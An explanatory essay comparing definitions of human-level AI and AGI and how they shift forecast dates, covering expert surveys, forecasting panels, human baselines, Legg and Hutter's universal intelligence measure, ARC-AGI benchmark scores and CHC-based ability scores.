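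Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, defines AGI by sets of tests. For its "weakly general" question, one system must pass a typed Turing test, score 90% on a hard version of the Winograd schemas (sentences with ambiguous pronouns), reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. For the harder question, it must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, use a robot to assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on the broad exam MMLU with no subject below 75%, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. These criteria are much easier to check than "most professions", but a system could meet all of them and still be unable to hold a job.

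The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition based on jobs for its panel of experts and superforecasters. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote describes the target as AI that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is considerably harder to meet because one professional in ten is at or above the 90th percentile.

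The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two of the most demanding definitions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) as AI that is "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks", and also describes it as able to automate all white-collar work. The second definition, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), covers only AI research. AI meets it roughly when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Nobody can observe this preference directly, because no company has to make that choice.

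| Definition | Compared with | Work covered | Physical work | Cost limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation game | A person in conversation | Five minutes of typed chat | No | None |
| HLMI (Müller and Bostrom) | Typical human | Most professions | Where the job needs it | None |
| HLMI (AI Impacts) | Human workers | Every task | Yes | Cheaper than people |
| Full automation of labour | Human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Cheaper than people |
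| Competent AGI | Median skilled adult | Most cognitive tasks | No | None |
| Metaculus, harder question | Fixed pass marks | Four tests | A model car | None |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | No | Five times human labour |
| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all white-collar tasks | No | None |
| SAR | World's best researchers | AI research | No | None |

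### All tasks or most of them

A machine that equals a typical person at every task is much more capable than a typical person. Burnell and colleagues propose measuring systems on ten mental abilities and treat a score above the human median on all ten as an important stage. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Nobody could meet the AI Impacts standard of doing every task better than the people who do it for a living.

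The forecast date can move by decades depending on the share of human tasks that AI must be able to do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks that people are paid for. The median forecast gave an even chance of reaching 90% in 25 years (2043) and 99% in 50 years (2068). On these forecasts, the last nine percentage points take as long as the previous 68.5. The same people answered both questions, so the gap is good evidence of how much the definition can move the date.

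Müller and Bostrom describe a 2009 poll that asked 21 people at a conference on AGI when AI would reach different milestones. The respondents gave an even chance of AI passing a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-level research by 2045. They expected the step from the school exam to the Turing test to take ten years, twice as long as the step from the Turing test to Nobel-level research.

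Including physical work in the definition of human-level can make the forecast date later, even when a machine's mental abilities are extraordinary. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that a system might threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. A forecast that requires physical skills is therefore of little use to a government worried about cyberattacks, but it is what someone planning for the future of plumbing needs.

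Definitions also differ in how good the work has to be. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The researchers expect that, if recent trends continue, leading models will do most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. That quality may be enough for an employer who needs a routine summary, but it is a much lower bar than outperforming nine professionals in ten.

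Cost seems to affect the date less, at least for software. If better methods improve efficiency 3.2-fold a year, as estimated, a system that costs five times as much as a person will cost the same as a person after about 17 months. At the low end of the estimate's range, 1.5-fold a year, this takes four years. Cheaper chips would shorten both waits. Requiring machines to be cheaper than people therefore adds years to the date when computing is the main expense, but it probably can't add decades. The delay could be longer for robots, because motors and joints don't get cheaper nearly as fast.

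### The width of the human range

People differ so much in ability that "human-level" can describe machines built decades apart. The chess program Mac Hack entered tournaments in 1967 and played like a weak club member. Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. At the historical rate of about 50 rating points a year, a program would need 36 years to get from a beginner's rating of about 1,000 to a champion's 2,800. If each doubling of speed adds 60 points, the same gain takes 30 doublings, or about a billion times the computing power. Carlsmith's main estimate of the brain's computing power spans only 13 doublings, so for chess the choice of human opponent matters more than the uncertainty about the brain.

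Go took even longer. The first Go program, in 1968, could beat only complete beginners, and AlphaGo didn't beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, until 2016.

Machines have passed through the range of human performance much faster on other tasks. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs. Two people also took the test. One got 5.1% of the images wrong and the other 12%, partly through lack of practice. The best program of 2010 got 28.2% wrong, but winning programs passed the weaker person in 2013 and the stronger one in 2015. In transcribing telephone calls, programs cut their error rate from above 15% in 2011 to the human rate of 5–6% by 2017. The best entrants to a 2016 contest on Winograd schemas barely did better than chance, but by 2022 a language model scored 96.1% on a harder set, above the human score of 94%.

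The decades for chess and the two years for image recognition cover different spans of human ability, so they don't show that the time needed to cross the human range has shrunk. Two people labelling photographs cover only a small part of that range, whereas the chess range runs from beginners to someone who has trained since childhood. Investment also differed, since companies were investing heavily in image recognition by 2013 and nobody spent comparable sums on chess in 1970.

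Yudkowsky argued that because all human brains have nearly the same size and design, the least intelligent person and Einstein are very close together on a scale that also includes mice and superintelligent machines. If so, a steadily improving AI would pass from one to the other very quickly. Chess and Go are evidence against this for particular skills, although much of the gap between a beginner and a champion comes from practice rather than innate differences. The argument may still hold for the ability to learn, which ratings at a single game don't measure.

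Defining human-level by the best person instead of a typical one delays the forecast date by roughly the gap in their ability divided by the rate of machine progress. In chess, the delay was about three decades. If machines now improve much faster on most mental tasks, the delay for those tasks might be only a few years.

### What a human baseline needs

Comparing AI systems with people requires a human baseline, a measurement of how well people do on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the AI systems, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and access to tools. Each system then gets a percentile, the share of the sample it outperforms.

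Whether a machine counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, while "Levels of AGI" compares machines with skilled adults. About one American adult in 200 is a lawyer. If every lawyer drafts contracts better than every other adult, the median lawyer is at about the 99.75th percentile of adults. A machine could reach the 99th percentile at drafting contracts and still be worse than nearly every lawyer.

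Estimating a high percentile also requires testing many people. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%, so beating all 100 would not show that a machine had reached the 99th percentile. Burnell and colleagues avoid using the best score in the sample as a standard because its uncertainty is hard to estimate. With only two people, as on ImageNet, even the median is unreliable. If the weaker of the two had been the only person to take the test, programs would have reached "human level" two years earlier.

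Tools complicate the comparison between AI and humans because AI systems increasingly come with them built in. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit that this is like crediting a person with more intelligence for owning a calculator. The fair comparison depends on the purpose. For a forecast of what happens to accountants, the relevant comparison is with accountants who have their spreadsheets, and probably their AI assistants too. But if they have AI assistants, the human baseline rises every time AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this by fixing the baseline at professionals' 2025 performance, and the definition of SAR avoids it by giving the human team no AI.

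Time and pay matter because people do badly when they hurry or don't care. A volunteer who gets a flat fee for finishing 50 puzzles has an incentive to guess, while someone who earns a bonus for each correct answer will try harder. A baseline from the flat-fee volunteer therefore sets the human level too low and makes machines seem to reach it too early. A time limit much shorter than people would take at work has a similar effect. Burnell and colleagues also recommend recording how quickly a system answers, since fixing a bug in one minute is more useful than fixing it in six hours.

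Few published benchmarks have a human baseline this good. When a developer announces that a model has passed human performance, the comparison may be with two graduate students or a few dozen online workers.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an AI Impacts survey from October 2023 that asked about both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The survey drew answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, 15% of those contacted. The HLMI forecast combines answers from 1,714 of them, and the forecast for full automation of labour combines answers from 774. Each date in the table is the year by which the average probability reaches 50%.

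| Survey | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These answers seem to contradict each other. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. The researchers received one question or the other at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions.

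Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They may have estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. Or the preceding questions may have affected their answers, because people in the full-automation group first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated.

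The jobs respondents named are evidence against the physical-work explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science, healthcare, management, and arts and media. If respondents had seen robotics as the main obstacle, they would surely have named more jobs like building and plumbing. The list fits better with the idea that people are more cautious when they think about a specific hard job, such as running a hospital, than when they are asked about "every task".

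A second change of wording also had a large effect. Half the researchers gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, and the second group put it 34 years away. AI Impacts weights the two wordings equally because it doesn't know which is more accurate.

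The two effects add up. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) sets out the raw answers. The median researcher asked to name a year for HLMI gave it an even chance within 20 years, while the median researcher asked for the probability of full automation gave it a 10% chance within 50 years. A journalist could use the same survey to report either that AI experts expect machines to overtake us by 2043 or that they think it very unlikely by 2073.

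Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, used medians instead of averages, and got 2073. He recommends giving a range instead, from a 20% chance by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A range is sensible because 2073 is a compromise between two incompatible sets of answers. Most people who cite the survey's dates leave out the later one. Of 20 papers that Adamczewski checked, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the earlier date, for HLMI, and one gave both.

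AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* from late 2025 still described the results as "coming soon", and they don't seem to have come out since. The newest published results from this series therefore show what researchers thought within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

The forecast date also depends on who is asked, even when the wording is identical. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI to 849 people. The median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among non-experts. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74.

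Müller and Bostrom's headline date, 2040, depends on who replied. People from AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 responses and gave a median of 2040. The other three groups, which included 29 of the most cited authors in AI, gave medians between 2048 and 2050.

### Forecasts in 2026

The forecasts below are the most recent for each definition. They are not all forecasts of the same kind, and some depend on conditions.

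| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Target | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Every task, better and cheaper | 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | October 2023 | Every occupation, better and cheaper | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | 90th-percentile professional, non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
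| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | About the start of 2026 | Its two sets of tests | Around 2030 |
| Participants in an AI forecasting survey (AI Futures Project) | For the 2025 survey | Every cognitive task | Median 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

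The Metaculus entry is approximate. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates based on its criteria, including those that require a robot, have moved from 50 years away to about five years from 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates look earlier than they are because they are conditional. The panel first gave the probability that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both groups. They then gave a date, assuming that this happens. The median expert's distribution has a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% turns these into 20%, 40% and 60%, so the unconditional median is in the late 2050s. This is a rough estimate, because it multiplies medians from two separate questions. The dates are also for when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it arrives, or before it does.

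Panel members at least put some effort into their answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), an earlier report on the same project, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while AI Impacts asks its respondents for 15 minutes.

Lifland and colleagues brought their dates forward in November 2026, mainly because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive in the group, had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The whole group now thinks SAR is likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives SAR in July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty. Extending researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives the middle of 2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match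 METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate, so they are less independent than they look. If much of the acceleration was a one-off gain, the straight line is too steep and the dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusion.

### Disagreement about words and about the world

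Part of the spread in the table reflects different definitions rather than different expectations. The same people give 2043 for 90% of tasks and 2068 for 99%. Similarly, someone who expects SAR in 2027 and robot plumbers in 2045 could agree completely with someone who says AGI is 20 years away, if the second person's definition of AGI includes plumbing.

Definitions can't explain the largest gap among the 2026 forecasts, because the harder target has the earlier date. TED-AI has to beat top experts at virtually everything, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in each job. Yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, and the institute's experts give 2050 for AGI. If both groups used the same definition, their dates would be even further apart. The institute's definition also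 limits cost, but that accounts for a few years of the gap at most.

Some of the remaining gap comes from what the forecasts allowed for and when they were made. The institute's panel had to allow for regulation, war and anything else that might slow AI down, while Lifland and colleagues left a deliberate slowdown out of their forecast of SAR. The panel also answered six months before METR's report. But before that report came out, Kokotajlo's forecasts were already decades earlier than the panel's, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how AI will develop.

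People also disagree widely when they answer identical questions. Among researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey who named a year for an even chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from seven to 50 years away. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought they differed from the typical AI researcher on this date, 44% said not much and only 10% said a lot. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

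Short-term forecasting results haven't settled when to expect HLMI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's developments about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects AGI to take several decades. They differ crucially over what will follow from better benchmark scores, so they could agree on every score for the coming year and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart.

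## Can general intelligence be measured apart from particular jobs and exams?

Most definitions of human-level AI are lists of jobs, tasks or tests, and the forecast date depends on the list. Some researchers have tried to avoid choosing a list by starting from a theory of intelligence. Computer scientists have defined intelligence as success across all possible environments, or as efficiency at learning new skills. Psychologists have sorted human thinking into abilities that testers can also look for in a machine.

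### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared psychologists' definitions and took from them the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula adds up the agent's success over every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for all μ in E

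- π is the agent, which can be anything that picks its next action from what has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pushing buttons.
- μ is an environment. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay more than 1 in total.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
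- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on some chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation fitting the facts is the best. Intelligence tests rely on it too. For example, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

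Two of their example environments show how the sum works. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward only when it presses a different one from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and slide down in the next round for 16 times the resting reward. All the rewards halve each round. An agent that always switches buttons earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, which totals 1/2. On the slide, always resting earns 1/16 and always climbing earns 1/3.

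Suppose the shortest program on machine A takes two bits for the buttons and four for the slide, giving weights of 1/4 and 1/16, and that on machine B the lengths are reversed. (Real programs would be longer.)

| Agent | Reward from buttons | Reward from slide | Υ on machine A | Υ on machine B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-sighted: switches buttons, always rests | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.129 | 0.047 |
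| Slide specialist: never switches, always climbs | 0 | 1/3 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| Planner: switches buttons, always climbs | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.146 | 0.115 |

The planner does best on both machines, but the other two agents swap places. Legg and Hutter argued that the choice of reference machine hardly matters, because any such machine can simulate another by running a translation program, so K changes by at most the length of that program. This limit on K is correct, but each one-bit change in K halves or doubles a weight. In the table, a change of two bits reverses a ranking, and a 100-bit translation program could change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

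Nobody can calculate any agent's true score, because there is no general way to calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to know what every shorter program produces. Some of those never finish running, and no general method can tell which ones. Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build.

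The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them. The weighting is a serious problem for forecasting. Legg and Hutter gave the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess, and chess is complex enough to have little weight. An accountant's office is far more complex than chess, so it would count for almost nothing, and an agent could fail at every human job and lose hardly any of its score.

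There is also no human level to aim for on Legg and Hutter's measure, because they didn't know how people would score. They thought people might not do much better than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for signals from the human senses.

### Efficiency at learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. Skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by programming in a task's rules or by letting a program practise millions of times. Under Chollet's definition, if two learners reach the same level on an unfamiliar task, the one that needed less prior knowledge and experience is more intelligent. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently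 as a human can.

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is designed to hold prior knowledge and experience fixed. Each task has a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The tasks require only basic ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Each task is also unique, so practice on one shouldn't help much with the next. If everyone starts with the same knowledge and gets the same few examples, differences in score should reflect differences in learning.

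ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids but uses rules with more steps. People take about five minutes per task, up from 30 seconds on the first version. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small video games that have no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. It is close to what psychologists call a dynamic test, which measures learning during the test itself. Legg and Hutter noted that such tests are expensive to run on people because a human tester has to respond at every step, and that software could do this instead.

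The score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves the player makes. For each level a machine completes, it gets (human moves ÷ machine moves)². A machine that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. The foundation stops the run at about five times the human number of moves. Later levels count for more. The human figure is roughly the median among testers who completed the level.

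That standard is higher than it looks. The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of ten testers finished it. Someone who finished only half the games would be well below the "human" score of 100%. The standard also changed soon after the launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, AI was originally compared with the second-best of the ten testers.

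The table gives leading scores on each version. The 2026 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* for July, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* for September and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for December. All ARC-AGI-3 scores use the foundation's standard set-up.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% |
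| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Competition winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
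| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Costs vary as much as scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 winner on ARC-AGI-2 spent about $0.20 per task. GPT-6 Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, or roughly $470 per game if that covers one attempt at each of the 55 games in the set. A person needs 20 minutes at most for nearly all of them, which would cost no more than about $33 at $100 an hour. By a definition of intelligence based on efficiency, GPT-6 Astra still falls short of people, but the official score leaves out money and computing.

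### What the ARC scores show

Some of the progress is real. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how models failed in the spring of 2026. They could identify what single actions did but couldn't combine the effects to infer how the game worked, and they often misidentified a new game as an old one such as Tetris or Breakout. By September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down the rules of each game in its own shorthand, which it used to plan. It needed fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. Developers had no access to the games in this set, so Astra couldn't have memorised the solutions.

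The first version, ARC-AGI-1, also detected an improvement in reasoning models that measures of training compute missed. Language models did badly on the test for five years, even as developers trained far larger ones. Scores rose sharply only with OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3. The foundation reports that models that answer without first working through the problem still did poorly in March 2026.

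But a score also depends heavily on the software around the model. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model saves. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, and the run cost less. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without. It is unclear which score a forecast should use. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems unfair to deny a machine the same ability, but different adapters make models from different companies harder to compare.

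OpenAI had raised this complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when it kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it. The right baseline is probably 13.3%, rather than the official 7.8% used in press coverage, because 13.3% makes the increase about threefold, as in OpenAI's title. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives 13.3% as the model's score on the easier public games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer are acceptable if the company reports them and the cost, but that software built for the test is not.

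That rule exists because custom software can supply the intelligence. In one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers had written after studying three other games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the software. Zeng and colleagues scored about 99% on the whole public set by having existing models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game.

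A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which defeats the attempt to hold experience fixed. The foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's written reasoning used ARC's correct number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt didn't mention ARC or the codes.

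Training on similar games may also be raising scores on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public, and it scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8. It improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on the genre. One private test can't settle whether that explains the gains, but such tests are useful evidence because a model that has become better at learning should improve on both.

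Small, specialised programs also do surprisingly well on ARC. A network of 76 million parameters, less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports a score of 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a search program that contains no neural network and costs $0.000035 per task. Nobody would call either program generally intelligent. A low ARC score is therefore better evidence that a system lacks some ability than a high score is that it has general intelligence.

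Researchers disagree about which ability ARC-AGI-3 measures. Models receive the picture as a grid of numbers, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that their main obstacle is perceiving what the numbers depict rather than planning. The foundation disagrees because the same model could solve some games from the same numbers once it had a good strategy. This seems to rule out perception as the obstacle in those games, though the custom software may have handled some of the perception.

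### Abilities from human psychology

Psychologists have tried to measure general intelligence for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, which most modern intelligence tests draw on, puts *g* at the top, a set of broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

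*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and lists tasks for testing each ability in any AI system. A system that scores 100% in total counts as an AGI under this definition.

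| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

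The scores for separate abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but couldn't retain anything new from its experience, which a new employee has to do from the first day. It knew a great deal but got only four points for retrieval, partly because retrieval also includes not making things up.

The psychology doesn't determine the total, though. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that an outside theory fixes the list of abilities, but that whoever builds the test still chooses how to adapt human tests, what weight each ability gets and how to combine the scores. These choices can make a large difference:

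- Hendrycks and colleagues left out bodily abilities. An older CHC list of 16 broad abilities, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, includes smell, touch and several kinds of movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) bases its own score on CHC but gives half the weight to sensing and moving, so a perfect mind without a body would get 50%.
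- The older list treats storing and retrieving memories as a single ability. Merging them and weighting the remaining nine abilities equally raises GPT-5 from 57% to 61%.
- A simple average lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area, and compares scores under averages that penalise weakness to different degrees. The geometric mean (multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root) gives GPT-5 zero, because one of its scores is zero.

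José Hernández-Orallo's *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes task-oriented tests of AI from ability-oriented ones. Most tests are task-oriented and measure how well a system does a particular task, such as playing chess. An ability-oriented test tries to measure a property that lets a system do well on a range of information-processing tasks. Hernández-Orallo notes that the chapters of an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception, roughly match the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model of human intelligence. But without a clearly defined task to score, the tester has to infer an ability from tasks that also involve other abilities. If a system fails a long arithmetic problem, it may be bad at arithmetic or it may have lost track of the text. To find out which, the tester would need problems that vary the length of the text and the difficulty of the arithmetic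 separately.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework takes this approach. Legg, who had once tried to define intelligence without reference to people, co-wrote it. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would use several private tasks for each faculty, and an independent body would check the results.

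The framework improves on the 2025 definition by reporting where a system stands among real people. Full marks on the AGI score are supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but Burnell and colleagues criticise existing measures for lacking solid human comparisons. Their own framework, however, is so far only a plan. The profiles they published are of imaginary systems, and they found few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition.

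The two teams drew on much of the same research but chose different lists of abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would record it separately because it depends partly on hardware. Attention and metacognition are main headings only in DeepMind's list.

### Do human abilities fit machines?

The CHC model describes how people differ from one another. Psychologists derived it with factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. Machines may not differ in the same way. A person who can repeat eight digits can probably also follow a conversation, so a short digit test is a reasonable sign of a wider ability. The test is less informative for a program, which can store a billion digits and still be unable to follow a conversation.

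Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any test has to start from them. They also test the narrow abilities one by one, which relies less on correlations found in people than inferring everything from a few broad tasks would. Burnell and colleagues concede more, saying it is likely that some human faculties don't matter for machines and that machines will turn out to have others that people lack. They defend their framework on the grounds that it covers what a system can do, however it does it.

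These replies work if the list is a checklist of things people can do. A machine that fails an item lacks something people have, however its own abilities are structured. But the replies don't justify treating one or two short tests as proof of a broad ability, because short tests are informative in people due to the correlations. A fair test of a machine needs many more tasks per ability than a test of a person, in more varied formats. Burnell and colleagues ask for this variety, which is one reason their plan will be expensive to carry out.

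### Turning these measures into dates

So far, two of these measures have both the human threshold and the growth rate that a forecast needs.

| Measure | Human threshold | Series over time | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence | Unknown | None | None |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100%, from testers' moves | March to December 2026 | 0.5% to 81% in about nine months |
| AGI score | 100%, by definition | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | About 12 points a year |
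| DeepMind's framework | Percentile in a human sample | None yet | None yet |
| Ability-oriented tests | Depends on testing people on the same tasks | Depends on repeating the tasks | Depends on the series |

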